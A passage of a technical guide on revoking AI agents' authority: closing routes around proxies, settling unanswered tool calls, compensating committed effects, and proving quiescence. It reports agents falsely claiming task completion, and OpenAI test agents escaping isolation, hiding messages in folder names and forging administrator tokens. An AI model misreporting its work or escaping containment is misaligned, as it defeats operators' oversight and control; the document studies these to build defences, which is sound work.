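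Like the wrapper, a proxy works only if the agent has no other route to the provider. *CONTINUITY* (2026) lists several routes that a company might overlook, including shell commands, browser automation and direct calls from a program. In one of its tests, an effect sent through such a route went through immediately, even though every check on the normal route still worked.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes three ways to close these routes. A program can scan the agent's configuration for built-in tools that duplicate the ones behind the proxy. The company can put the agent on a network whose only exit is the proxy. The strongest measure is to keep the provider's credentials on the proxy and give the agent only placeholders, so that a tool that bypasses the proxy has no credential to use.

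*Bounded Agents* (2026) recommends that a proxy block requests when it fails, as SoundGate's wrapper does, and treats the proxy as an addition to the provider's own checks. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* deliberately repeats some checks at the proxy and inside Kubernetes. The proxy can refuse a request earlier and has more information about the agent's task, but an agent can't bypass a check inside Kubernetes.

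A proxy also cannot take back a request it has forwarded. Zhou and Zhang point out that the company then needs the service carrying out the request to cooperate. The proxy can drain its open requests, but the operator learns little from this if the provider replies as soon as it has queued the work.

A proxy also can't combine its check and the provider's write into one atomic operation. Santos-Grueiro demonstrates this with GitHub's official MCP server. An agent asks the server to merge a code change after a reviewer has approved one version of it. A proxy can check the current version first, but someone may add code between that check and the merge. A second check has the same problem, and refusing to merge blocks work that the reviewer approved. In a test run, the server merged the newer, unapproved version.

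GitHub's API supports a condition that makes a merge fail if the version has changed, but the MCP tool had no field for it. A proxy could therefore set the condition only by calling GitHub's API directly instead of going through the MCP tool.

Santos-Grueiro found similar losses elsewhere. For each of 20 operations, he followed one important safety control from the provider's API to its programming library and then to the agent's tool. The libraries kept all 20 controls. The tools kept 11, left out two, weakened two, and moved five to a different point in the process. A company should look at the provider's API as well as its agent's tool before deciding that the provider offers no suitable check.

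## Settling unknown outcomes and undoing committed work

A fence rejects requests that arrive late, but the operator may also find a request that was sent before the revocation and never answered. Suppose that, besides the seven items in the example, the agent asked the payment provider at 13:59:50 to refund $250 to a second customer. The connection dropped at 13:59:55, before a reply arrived, and the operator revoked the session five seconds later.

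The refund may have gone through even though no reply arrived. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists three possibilities after a timeout: the action may have failed, taken effect or remained in flight. An *idempotency key* changes what a retry does in each case. It is an identifier that lets a service recognize a repeated request and apply it only once.

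| What happened to the first request | Status query at 14:00:10 | Retry without a key | Retry under the same key |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never reached the provider | No refund | One refund | One refund |
| The provider paid, but the reply got lost | Refund found | Two refunds | One refund, because the provider returns the first result |
| It is still waiting at the provider | No refund | Two refunds, once the first goes through | One refund |

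### What a status query can settle

The operator should start with a status query, because it changes nothing at the provider. If the query finds the refund, the provider has paid it. If it finds none, the refund may still be on its way, since the query returns the same result for the first and third rows of the table.

An agent that checks before retrying can still duplicate an action. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a study of duplicate effects, describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 published a product announcement and received a timeout. The model listed the account's recent posts, published the announcement again and reported the task as completed. The original request then took effect at the 90-second mark, so the announcement appeared twice.

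A query that finds no refund shows that none was made only if the provider limits how long a request can take. Suppose the provider promises to apply or drop every refund request within 60 seconds and to show each refund in its records within another 10. The request left at 13:59:50, so if a query at 14:01:00 or later finds nothing, the provider made no refund. Without such a promise, the ledger row has to stay *unknown*.

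*RetryBench* (2026), which tests how GPT models recover from unclear tool results, gives the model a similar option. The model can choose "unresolved" to end the recovery without claiming that the task is completed, whereas "stop" reports it as completed.

### Retrying under the same key

A retry under the same key prevents a second refund, but if the original request never reached the provider, the retry pays out the $250 that the operator may have revoked the session to prevent. The operator should retry only if the company still wants the refund, for example when the session was revoked only because the task had ended. The retry also needs the operator's own authority. A provider may recognize a key only within the account that first used it, so the operator should check this before switching credentials.

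The wrapper has to attach the key to the first request, because a provider cannot match a retry to a request that had no key. In another run from *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Claude Opus 5.5 put a key on its first attempt to post to Mastodon, a social network. The call timed out after the post had gone through, and the model's retry did not create a second post.

The wrapper should compute the key once and save it in the ledger before it sends the request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identifier, the type of action, its content and a block of time. If the blocks last an hour and the wrapper recomputes the key for each attempt, a request at 13:59:50 and its retry at 14:00:10 get different keys, and the customer receives two refunds.

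Keys also expire. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes business tools that return the saved result of the first request if the same key arrives again within a set period, 24 hours by default. An operator who retries a refund after a weekend could therefore issue a second one.

An operator can prevent duplicates and still not know what happened. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested this by injecting ten classes of faults on a single machine. In selected pairs of configurations, those with stable identifiers that the receiving service supported recorded no duplicates. But removing the ledger and related parts coincided with orphaned effects and lower recovery, and removing the step that compares records with the receiving service left outcomes ambiguous. The full system had about a seventh of the throughput of a version that let actions through when its safeguards failed.

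### Making sure the first request can never take effect

After a revocation, the operator usually wants to be sure that an unanswered request will not take effect later. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) sets out what this requires. AID-Guard is a gateway between agents and providers. When a user approves an action, the gateway creates one reservation, a database entry that permits one effect. If the provider's reply gets lost, the reservation stays in use, and the agent cannot get a replacement.

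Suppose a user approves one reimbursement email and the mail provider's reply never arrives. If the gateway assumed failure and authorized a second email, both could reach the recipient. AID-Guard therefore frees the reservation, or passes it to a single replacement request, only when it has evidence that the first request had no effect and that the provider will refuse it if it turns up later. The provider has to supply four things:

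1. An identifier that stays attached to the first request and its content.
2. A call that closes the request, so that the provider rejects any later delivery under that identifier.
3. A query that distinguishes a completed effect from a closed request.
4. Records of the closed request that last as long as anyone might try to recover it.

Cancelling the gateway's own retries may not stop a request, because a copy may already be on its way. AID-Guard refuses to submit a request if the agent's authority is revoked before the request is recorded as submitted. If revocation comes later, the request continues, and someone has to find out its result without sending it again.

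For the $250 refund, the operator would ask the provider to close the request, using its original identifier. If the provider confirms that the request is closed, the refund will not be paid. If the provider replies that the refund has already gone through, the operator can decide whether to recover the $250. If the provider doesn't offer a call for closing requests, the outcome may stay unknown.

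Tong and colleagues tested the method in the test mode of Stripe, a payment company, so no money moved. All 210 trials of the basic rules gave the outcome the researchers had specified in advance. In 30 more trials, Stripe cancelled a first payment, rejected a later attempt to confirm it and processed one replacement. In 10 others, the gateway crashed after Stripe had cancelled the payment but before recording the cancellation. After restarting, the gateway blocked a replacement until it had looked up the cancellation at Stripe.

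Tong and colleagues also sent a confirmation and a cancellation at the same time in 30 trials. The cancellation won every time, so these trials do not show what happens when the confirmation wins the race. They tested a confirmation arriving first only when the two requests were not racing. They also cancelled 10 emails scheduled through Resend, an email service, and sent one replacement for each, without duplicates. Resend keeps idempotency keys for only 24 hours, which limits how long the protection against duplicates lasts.

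The AID-Guard prototype increased the median time for a normal action from 2.9 seconds to 6.8, and it took an average of 14.5 seconds to establish that a request had no effect. An operator can probably accept that delay for a handful of unanswered calls.

### Choosing the next step with incomplete evidence

When the provider lacks some of these functions, the operator must choose whether to query again, wait, retry, compensate or hand the problem to someone else. Zhu, Chen and their colleagues built a program that lists every state consistent with the replies so far. It rejects any step that would add a violation in one of those states, however unlikely that state is. It would reject retrying the $250 refund without a key while the first request might still be waiting.

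They compared five ways of choosing among the permitted steps in 37 invented cases, which included billing chains and partly finished batches. The method that stopped immediately completed 2 cases. The other four, which ranged from fixed rules to a planner that looked several steps ahead, each completed 28. The planner incurred slightly lower simulated fees than the fixed rules (188 units versus 192) but took much more computing time (9.5 seconds versus 0.14). A company can therefore start with fixed rules.

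In two further cases, every method except stopping immediately reached the goal by the deadline, but Zhu and colleagues did not count either case as complete. In one, the effect happened but the provider offered no way to prove it. In the other, the effect happened after the authority for it had expired, because the provider didn't check authority at commit. Someone looking only at the business result would have counted the second case as a success.

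In a second experiment, two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, chose the steps. They completed 30 of 58 cases when given the planner's recommendation and 9 when given only the evidence. The program still blocked 123 unsafe proposals with the recommendation and 317 without it. The models also falsely claimed completion 76 times with the recommendation and 218 times without it, so an operator should not rely on an agent's account of what happened to a call.

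These programs received a complete list of the ways each provider might behave, including when a delayed request could take effect. An operator will rarely have a complete list, and if the provider's real behavior is missing from it, the program may permit a harmful step.

### Sagas and a booking that ends in a loss

Once the operator knows that an effect has committed, only a compensating transaction can counteract it. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) developed this idea in *Sagas* for databases in which one long transaction could hold up many short ones. They split the long transaction into a *saga*, a sequence of smaller transactions that lets other work run in between. The database system guarantees that either all the steps finish or compensating transactions run to amend the part that finished.

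Each step has a paired action that counteracts it, and the system runs these actions in the reverse order of the steps. If an agent books a trip in three steps and the third fails, the system counteracts the second step and then the first.

| Order | Action | Result | Company's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book the flight | Pays $500 | −$500 |
| 2 | Book the hotel | Pays $360 | −$860 |
| 3 | Book a rental car | No cars are available | −$860 |
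| 4 | Cancel the hotel | Gets $360 back | −$500 |
| 5 | Cancel the flight | Gets $425 back after a $75 fee | −$75 |

The reverse order matters because a later step may depend on an earlier one. If the hotel gave a discount to customers with a flight, cancelling the flight first might raise the price of the room or make it nonrefundable.

The saga ran correctly, but the company still lost $75. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), which applies sagas to agents, describes successful compensation as a return to the original state, although its own travel example includes cancellation fees.

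A compensation can also fail. If the request to cancel the flight times out, its outcome is unknown, as it was with the $250 refund. The operator wants the cancellation to happen, so it is usually right to repeat the request under its own idempotency key. If the airline refuses to cancel, the loss rises to $500 and a person has to take over.

A failed compensation may also have to delay the ones that follow it. Zhu and colleagues do not allow a program to undo an earlier step while a later step that depends on it still exists. If the hotel refuses to cancel and its price depends on the flight, the operator should not cancel the flight until someone has settled the hotel booking. If the two bookings are independent, the operator can cancel the flight without waiting.

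Compensation can also overwrite other people's work. Suppose the agent changed a customer's address at 13:00 and the customer corrected it at 13:30. Restoring the old address at 14:10 would erase the correction. The compensating transaction should therefore restore the old value only if the record still holds the value the agent wrote. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) raises the same problem for agents working concurrently on one system, where undoing one agent's actions may require coordinating with the others.

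### Effects that nobody can take back

In planning theory, as *POLAR* (2026) summarizes it, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. The flight booking fails this strict test because of the $75 fee. An operator needs to sort actions into at least three classes.

| Class | Example | What remains after the operator responds |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The agent changed a setting that nobody has used since | Only the record of the change |
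| Compensable | The agent booked a flight | A fee and a cancelled booking |
| Irreversible | The agent emailed a customer's data to a stranger | The stranger's copy |

An effect can move from one class to another. If the agent turns off nightly backups at 13:00, turning them back on at 14:00 restores everything. If nobody notices until the next morning, one backup is missing for good. So the undo action the wrapper saved at launch may be out of date by the time the operator needs it.

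Effects that spread to other people's machines are the hardest to undo. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a software package had run on 15 outside systems. Revoking a session has no effect on such systems. Withdrawing the package prevents new installations, but the owners have to find and repair whatever the package did on their machines.

*Delayed sending* keeps an irreversible effect cancellable for longer. For example, a proxy can hold item E in its own queue, or outbox. *Janus* (2026) describes two agent systems that do this. Atomix holds irreversible effects until the task commits, and Cordon checks the whole task before releasing anything from its outbox.

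The length of the delay determines how much an operator can still stop. If the outbox holds each email for 10 minutes, a revocation at 14:00 can stop every email the agent wrote after 13:50. That long a delay would make a password-reset email almost useless, so the company has to set the delay separately for each kind of message.

Reordering a task's steps can help without a fixed delay. In the travel example, the agent should email the itinerary to the traveler only after all three bookings have succeeded. Similarly, a company can often reserve the money for a card payment first and collect it at the end.

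### Who may undo the $400 refund

Item G, the $400 refund, is a compensable effect, but recovering the money needs fresh authority because permission to make a refund does not include permission to take the money back. Zhang also requires fresh authority for any compensation in *Agent libOS*.

The company could return authority to the agent for this one task, since the agent may have information about why it made the refund and which records it changed. But if an attacker was steering the agent, its notes and reasoning may still contain the attacker's instructions. The company would also be giving the agent a more dangerous power than it had before, because taking money from customers can do more harm than refunding them.

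A separate recovery service is safer. It doesn't need a language model, and its rights can be narrow:

- It can act only on refunds that the ledger lists under the revoked session.
- It can recover each refund once, up to the original amount.
- It can act only after a named person has approved the recovery.
- Its authority expires once the review is over.

The person has to decide whether the refund was wrong. If the customer was owed $400, automatically undoing everything the session did would create a second error. If the refund was wrong, the service can ask the provider to cancel it while the provider still allows this. Otherwise the company has to ask the customer for the money, and the customer may refuse.

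The service depends on the ledger, so it cannot recover a refund that the wrapper never recorded. The service is also a target for attackers, although its limited rights reduce what they could steal by taking it over. Returning authority to the agent makes more sense after a task ends routinely, when the work needs judgment and nobody suspects the agent. Even then, the agent should receive a new grant, under a new epoch, that covers only the repair.

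Researchers have hardly tested this situation. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on long-lived agents, found only 27 with any way to roll back changes. None of them measured how well a system can undo a tool's effects after the authority behind them has lapsed.

### Recovery from a plan and recovery from a log

The two best-documented systems for compensating agents' actions both respond to failed tasks, not to revocations. They differ in how much of the recovery they leave to a language model.

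In SagaLLM, a model plans the task and a compensating action for each step before the work begins. The system keeps a record of events, uses separate agents to check the plan, and revises the plan when something goes wrong. Chang and Geng tested the idea in March 2025 on four planning problems, such as getting guests and their clothes to a wedding on time. At 13:00 in one problem, an accident tripled travel times to the airport. DeepSeek R1's revised plan had a driver leave for the airport at 13:05, although he had already arrived there at 12:40.

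That error shows why recovery needs a record that the model cannot rewrite. But the experiments were about schedules, so they did not test whether SagaLLM could cancel a real booking. Chang and Geng mostly present individual plans and do not report success rates over repeated runs.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, start from a log of what the agent actually did. RAC works in these steps:

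1. It records every tool call before the call runs, and then records the result.
2. If a call fails, it retries the call when the fault looks temporary.
3. If that doesn't work, it asks a model for an alternative tool.
4. If that fails too, it goes through the log in reverse order and compensates each completed call.

To undo a call, RAC needs to identify the tool that reverses it. It checks the developer's settings first, then the tool's own description, and queries a model only if neither names one. In most of the experiments, a model matched tools with their reversals, so recovery still relied partly on a model even with the log.

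Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with a plain agent built on LangGraph. The first three rows below come from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The remaining rows come from three tasks the researchers added, whose instructions did not mention the failure.

| Test | Plain agent | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Retail service | 90% | 98% | 100% |
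| Telecom service | 45% | 100% | 99% |
| Temporary machine faults | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Permanent machine faults | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Third flight booking fails, so the first two need cancelling | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

A system could succeed on τ²-bench by declining a task and leaving no changes in place. SagaLLM actually completed only 2% of the telecom tasks, while RAC completed 99%. RAC also used far fewer tokens and much less time on some planning problems. On the wedding problem, it used about 10,000 tokens and 15 seconds, compared with 250,000 tokens and 646 seconds for SagaLLM.

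SagaLLM's weakness was replanning. On the task with permanent faults, when Perera and colleagues removed its limits, it went through 10 rounds of planning and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. If each compensation had been a real cancellation, the recovery could have done far more damage than the original fault.

The flight task in the last row most resembles undoing a revoked session's work, and RAC failed one of its three runs. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model than the Gemini 2.5 Flash used for the main results, all three systems failed every run of this task. Perera and colleagues attribute such drops to hallucinations. Three runs per task are too few to rank the systems precisely. The paper also reports RAC's score on another problem as both three out of three and one out of three. Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before it would run,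 so they may not have tested it as Chang and Geng intended.

A log is still the better starting point after a revocation, because it survives the agent and doesn't depend on a plan. An operator would have to change three things in RAC:

- **Its access.** RAC compensates through ordinary tools such as `cancel_flight`. The recovery program needs its own handle to them, because the operator has cut the session's handles.
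- **Its assumption about missing pairs.** If RAC can't find a tool that reverses a call, it assumes the call had no side effects. That is convenient for a command that prints text, but it would treat a sent email as harmless. After a revocation, such a call should go to a person for review.
- **Its scope.** RAC rolls back everything in its log, including work the company wants to keep. In its published pseudocode, the first failed compensation also ends the rollback, which leaves earlier actions in place.

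### Repairing a breach without erasing it

Suppose the $250 refund was still pending at the provider at 14:00:00 and went through at 14:00:20, although the operator's policy forbade any effect after the revocation. At 15:10 the recovery service gets the money back. Perera and colleagues call a run reliable if it leaves no unintended side effects, whatever the outcome. By that standard, the recovery has worked, because the company's accounts are in order.

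Zhu and colleagues, like Santos-Grueiro, judge the whole history of a task, so the forbidden refund would still make the task a failure. Zhu and colleagues applied this rule to three of their 37 cases, although the recovery program had not caused the violation in any of the three.

The first standard is useful for deciding what still needs repair, but the second is the right one for judging whether a revocation worked, because other people can act on an effect before anyone reverses it. The customer may have spent the $250 by 15:10, and taking it back could leave them overdrawn. The ledger should therefore keep the refund and its recovery as separate entries. If the recovery replaced the refund, nobody reading it could tell that the provider had paid out money 20 seconds after the revocation.

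## Carrying out a revocation and checking that it is complete

If an operator stops, refuses and undoes an agent's work in the wrong order, one step can cancel the effect of another. For example, if the operator reverses a change while the job that made it is still running, the job may make the change again.

### The order of steps

1. *Stop issuing authority.* The operator cuts the tool handles, blocks new launches, advances the session's epoch and tells every issuer to refuse renewals. Otherwise the session could replace whatever the operator stops.
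2. *Install fences.* The receiving services start refusing requests made under the old epoch. Fences can stop carriers that are missing from the ledger, and they catch retries that later cancellations set off.
3. *Disable triggers.* The operator deletes the session's schedules and webhooks and turns off retry rules, so that stopped jobs don't come back.
4. *Cancel and kill.* The operator stops parents before their children. By now nothing should be adding new jobs, so the number still running should only fall.
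5. *Drain to a deadline.* The operator waits for work that nobody could stop or that the policy allows to finish. The fences have to make an exception for work in the second group. Anything still running at the deadline goes into the report as unfinished.
6. *Settle unknown outcomes.* The operator queries providers about unanswered requests. An earlier query could miss a request that was still on its way.
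7. *Compensate.* The recovery service reverses effects once the operator knows what they are. It needs a new grant, because the fences would refuse the old one.
8. *Report.* The operator states which services the check covered, which effects occurred after the revocation and what remains unknown.

This order applies to each carrier separately. If a process is copying customer data to an unknown address, the operator should kill it immediately instead of waiting for an unrelated service to install its fence.

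Within each step, the operator should start with the effect that has the earliest commit point. Zhan and colleagues build this into their containment system, which relies on a control command only if it should arrive before the effect occurs. They allow 400 milliseconds for delivery and 50 for planning, so a command to stop item E, the email due at 14:00:30, has to leave by 14:00:29.55. But at the busiest site in their main tests, the 99th-percentile delivery time reached 2.3 seconds. Allowing for that delay would move the deadline to about 14:00:27.6.

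Their system also blocks more than it needs to at first. It puts temporary holds around everything the fault may have reached, waits until every site confirms its lasting blocks, and then releases the healthy work. In their main tests, no faulty command got through after that confirmation, but they assume that agents don't try to evade the system. An operator could do the same with item F, the shared worker, by holding all its output for a few seconds while working out which jobs depend on the revoked session.

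### The seven items from 14:00:00

Suppose the operator suspects that an attacker has been steering the agent, so the policy forbids every effect after 14:00:00. The company keeps a job ledger, and its database and mail service can check epochs.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The operator cuts the tool handles, blocks launches and advances the epoch from 7 to 8 |
| 14:00:02 | The database and mail service begin refusing epoch 7; the operator denies the older sessions of the cloud job's role, which AWS may take minutes to apply |
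| 14:00:05 | The operator saves a copy of the 02:00 schedule and deletes the original |
| 14:00:08 | The operator cancels the database update, kills the build's control group, calls `TerminateJob` for the cloud job and stops the customer export on the shared worker |
| 14:00:12 | The ledger switches the worker's index rebuild to the second session's grant |
| 14:00:30 | The mail service compares the epochs and refuses to send the email |
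| 14:00:38 | AWS Batch kills the cloud job's container |
| 14:05:00 | A second search by tag finds no further jobs |
| 15:10:00 | The recovery service gets back the $400, after a reviewer has found that the refund was wrong |
| 02:05:00 | No new run has started |

The fence alone would stop the database update if the database rechecks the epoch just before committing. Cancelling the update at 14:00:08 saves about half a minute of work and releases its locks sooner.

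The cloud job does the most damage. It makes two writes a second, and AWS may not yet have applied the denial, so the job can make 76 writes in the 38 seconds before its container stops. Calling `TerminateJob` at 14:00:01 would have prevented only 14 of them, because the container can keep running for up to 30 seconds after the call. To prevent many more, the company would need a fence at the service that receives the writes.

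The final states include the unanswered $250 refund, which was also outstanding at 14:00:00 but is not one of the seven items. In this version, the payment provider has no API call that closes a request and sets no limit on how long a request can take.

| Item | Final state | Main evidence | Effects of the session after 14:00:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Database update | Rolled back | The original command ended with an error | None |
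| B. Detached watcher | Killed | The control group is empty, and changing a source file triggers no upload | One upload at 14:00:06 |
| C. Cloud job | Stopped | AWS Batch shows FAILED with the operator's reason; the credential expired at 14:30 | 76 writes |
| D. Schedule | Deleted | No run by 02:05 | None |
| E. Customer email | Refused | The mail service kept the refused message | None |
| F. Shared worker | Export stopped; invoice and index rebuild continue under the second session | The worker's job list and the receipt for the switch | Eight seconds of exporting |
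| G. $400 refund | Recovered | The ledger has separate entries for the refund and its recovery | None |
| $250 refund | Unknown | The provider shows no refund, which does not rule out a late one | Unknown |

If an operator reports only that all seven items were dealt with, the report omits the 76 writes, the upload and part of a customer list, all of which the policy forbade. Someone has to review those effects and decide which to reverse.

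### Two idle services and a message between them

The evidence for the cloud job and the worker came from two services, each of which checked only its own jobs. Suppose the cloud job had sent the worker a request for another export at 13:59:58, and the network delayed it. At 14:00:40 the cloud service correctly reports no jobs for the session, because its job has ended. The worker also correctly reports none, because the request hasn't arrived. The request arrives at 14:00:45, and unless a fence rejects it, the worker starts a new export.

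*Termination detection* means establishing that a group of communicating programs has finished. Dijkstra and Scholten (1980), in *Termination Detection for Diffusing Computations*, solved it with acknowledgements. When a message starts an idle program working, the program acknowledges that message only once it is idle again and has received acknowledgements for every message it has sent. When the program that started the work has all its acknowledgements, no other program is working and no message is in transit.

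In the example, the cloud job could not be considered finished until the worker had completed the export and acknowledged the request. But if the operator kills the cloud job, no program is left to receive the acknowledgement. An operator who stops programs by force therefore needs a check that can run outside those programs.

*Algorithms for Distributed Termination Detection* (Mattern, 1987) develops methods that count messages. An outside program collects each service's counts of messages sent and received. If the cloud service has sent three messages to the worker and the worker has received two, one is still in transit.

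A single count can mislead when the program queries the services at different times. Suppose the cloud service is idle at 14:00:40, having sent three messages, the third of which is stuck. At 14:00:41 the worker sends the cloud service a message. The cloud service becomes active, replies with two more messages and goes idle again. Both replies arrive before the stuck message, and at 14:00:43 the worker is idle too.

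| Count | Cloud service | Worker | Total sent | Total received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, at 14:00:40 and 14:00:43 | 3 sent, 0 received | 1 sent, 4 received | 4 | 4 |
| Second, at 14:00:44 and 14:00:45 | 5 sent, 1 received | 1 sent, 4 received | 6 | 5 |

The first totals match even though a message is still travelling, because the worker's total includes two messages that the cloud service sent after its own count. One of Mattern's methods avoids this error by counting twice and comparing the total received in the first count with the total sent in the second. Here those totals are 4 and 6, so the work isn't finished.

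Both methods depend on an idle program staying idle until a message arrives, but a schedule can start work without one. The methods also wait for every program to become idle, whereas item F's worker may keep working for the second session indefinitely. After a revocation, the operator needs a check that follows one grant of authority across all the services that may still act on it.

### The quiescence protocol

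Zhu and Wang published such a check in September 2026 and called it *root-scoped quiescence*. The "root" is the grant the operator is retiring. Their protocol has four main parts.

The **epoch cut** is a single database transaction that retires epoch 7 and advances the counter to 8. It also finalizes the list of services to check and the list of messages already sent under epoch 7. From then on, no issuer can create, renew or extend authority under epoch 7. Jobs that already hold such authority can still use it, because the transaction does not change other companies' systems.

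Each service verifies the cut, then installs its own local fence and refuses any attempt that comes after it. If the mail service's fence goes in at 14:00:02, an email that passes its last authorization check at 14:00:01 still goes out, even though the cut has already happened. The service must then issue a signed receipt that identifies the operation, the authority behind it and the operation's place in the service's log. Each service relies on the order of entries in its own log, so the services' clocks don't have to be synchronized.

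**Message accounting.** Every message between services has a unique identifier and must end in one of three ways: a known job accepts it, a fence rejects it, or it expires under a deadline that the service enforces. The protocol compares identifiers instead of totals, so the two replies in the counting example could not be counted in place of the stuck message.

Each service signs a statement about its own jobs, messages and fence. A separate program then combines the statements and returns one of three verdicts.

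| Verdict | When the protocol returns it | What the operator does next |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every listed service has a fence, and the evidence accounts for every job, message and earlier effect | Relies on the retired grant having no further effects at those services |
| Not quiescent | The evidence shows a specific problem, such as a running job or an undelivered message | Stops that work or moves it to another valid grant |
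| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, but shows no specific problem | Obtains the evidence or isolates the service |

If one service has a running job and another doesn't answer, the verdict is "not quiescent", because a known running job takes priority over a missing answer. Neither of the last two verdicts changes to "quiescent" just because a timeout has passed, the operator has run out of retries or the agent claims to have stopped.

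In the example, the $250 refund makes the verdict "indeterminate", whatever happens to the seven items. Without that refund, the verdict could be "quiescent" despite the cloud job's 76 writes, provided the service had accepted them before its fence and issued a receipt for each. The verdict covers only what can still happen, so the operator has to report those writes separately.

Zhu and Wang prove that the protocol never returns a false "quiescent" verdict if nine assumptions hold. The hardest assumption to meet is probably that the list covers every service and route the authority can reach. The remaining evidence would not reveal an unlisted service. A model of a single service can also leave out part of the route. For example, Santos-Grueiro's first model of Kafka ended before the step where a server stores a message, so it missed the paused write that Kafka later stored.

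### Why an opaque service cannot pass

An *opaque* service gives outsiders no reliable way to find or block leftover work. It has no complete job list, fence, enforced expiry time or trustworthy final receipt. Zhu and Wang show that such a service can never earn the first verdict, by comparing two possible situations:

- In the first, the service has no work left from the revoked session.
- In the second, it holds one delayed request that will issue a refund tomorrow.

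Everything an outsider can observe today is the same in both situations. A checker that returns "quiescent" in the first must therefore also return it in the second, where that verdict is wrong. A checker that never returns "quiescent" avoids this error but fails to recognize that the first situation is quiescent. Random choices don't help, because the checker would return each verdict with the same probability in both situations, so the safe verdict is "indeterminate".

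More queries of the same kind can't change this, however long the operator waits. The payment provider in the example would have to add something, such as a call that closes the $250 request or a limit on how long a request can take.

Because the standard is this strict, one uncooperative service can prevent the first verdict forever. The operator may still decide that the remaining risk is acceptable, but should record that decision without changing the verdict.

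### How Zhu and Wang tested the protocol

The test suite has 17 cases, which run on one machine. The central comparison tests three kinds of control on the same scheduled effect. The controller intervenes only after a separate worker process confirms that it has scheduled the effect. The worker acknowledges the cancellation before it attempts the effect, so from the controller's side the work appears to have stopped.

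| Control | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation alone | 2 | The effect went through in both |
| Epoch cut without a fence | 1 | The effect went through |
| Epoch cut with a fence | 2 | The fence refused the effect in both |

The effect and its timing were the same in each case, so the refusal can be attributed to the fence. The fence also worked in two harder cases, one where the program restarted after installing it, and one where a second process had opened the ledger before the cut and had to reload the current state before attempting the effect.

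The program returned "indeterminate" in both cases with missing evidence. It returned "not quiescent" for a running job, a message in transit, and the cut without a fence.

Zhu and Wang also wrote a separate checker that reads the record, or trace, of each run and works out the correct result without using the protocol's code. It accepted all 17 traces. They then altered traces in 44 ways, for example by moving a message's sending time to after the cut, and recalculated the digital fingerprints so that they would not expose the change. The checker still rejected all 44, so it was checking the order and meaning of events as well as the fingerprints.

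The tests used no live provider. Their effects were harmless entries in a local file, and names such as "MCP task" only labelled kinds of service. The results show that the code follows its rules in cases its designers chose, but not whether a real mail or payment service could supply the fences and receipts the protocol requires.

### What OpenAI had to stop after cutting access

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face systems. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes how much remained after the company first cut the agents' access.

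The agents had taken control of Artifactory, a service that supplied their software packages, and were using it as a shared message board. On July 5, OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It brought a rebuilt version online the next day without the shared credential, and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7. On July 8, agents reached the internet again and created a new message board by writing messages into folder names. The people leading the response had not yet recognized the importance of the first board.

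Material from earlier runs gave later agents authority, but this was not a revoked session continuing to run, since the tests after July 7 had their own access. On July 19, agents using a different model found an encrypted signing key in Artifactory's storage, along with the means to decrypt it and code for forging access tokens. They used these to make a new administrator token, which Artifactory accepted. Revoking tokens one by one would not have stopped this, because anyone with the key could make another.

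After an alert that day, responders had to deal with several kinds of carrier.

| What remained | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Groups of containers that the model had created | Terminated six on July 20 |
| Administrator accounts that the model had created | Removed 22 on July 20 |
| Repositories the agents used for messages | Disabled 311 on July 20 |
| Compromised machines | Reinstalled them and began rebuilding the cluster, database and storage around them |
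| Files on another company's platform | Began a process to preserve and remove them |
| The cybersecurity test itself | Stopped active runs and then blocked new ones |

By July 23, OpenAI had received reports that every workload using the family of research models had shut down. On July 29, responders found and shut down one more checkpoint, or saved version, from that family, which had received little traffic. The report describes no harm from this checkpoint, but its late discovery shows that a list of running work can be incomplete even after several days of investigation.

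OpenAI is developing tools to find and halt test workloads across the company, selecting them by agent, workload or task. It is also adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. A company that runs agents can test its own revocation procedure in a similar way before an incident.

### Running a revocation drill

In a drill, one team plants jobs in a test account, and another revokes the session without knowing where the jobs are. Each job repeatedly writes its identifier and the time to a log that only the first team can read. The jobs should include every kind the company's agents can create, such as a detached process, a cloud job with a saved credential, a schedule and a queued email. A few should be hard to find, for example because they have no tag or run in another region.

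The first team should also plant some valid jobs that share a worker with the revoked session. Otherwise the second team could get a perfect score by shutting everything down.

Suppose the first team plants 12 jobs for the session and 3 valid ones, and the second team reports at 14:06 that the revocation is complete except for one unknown.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result in this drill |
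|---|---|---|
| Time to last effect | Last log entry from a planted job, minus the revocation time | 38 seconds for the 10 stopped jobs; still rising for the survivor |
| Survivors | Planted jobs that can still act but that the report omits or lists as stopped | 1, in a region nobody searched |
| Unknowns | Jobs whose state the second team could not establish | 1 |
| Valid jobs stopped | Valid jobs that ended or lost access | 0 of 3 |

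The survivor is a more serious failure than the unknown because the report gave no warning of it. Zhu and Wang likewise required their test suite to produce no false "quiescent" verdicts, but accepted "indeterminate" as correct when evidence was missing. If a company penalizes teams for every unknown, they may start guessing instead of reporting it.

The first team should keep watching the log until the longest timer, credential lifetime and retry period have all passed, which may take more than a day. It also needs its own way to stop every planted job afterwards.

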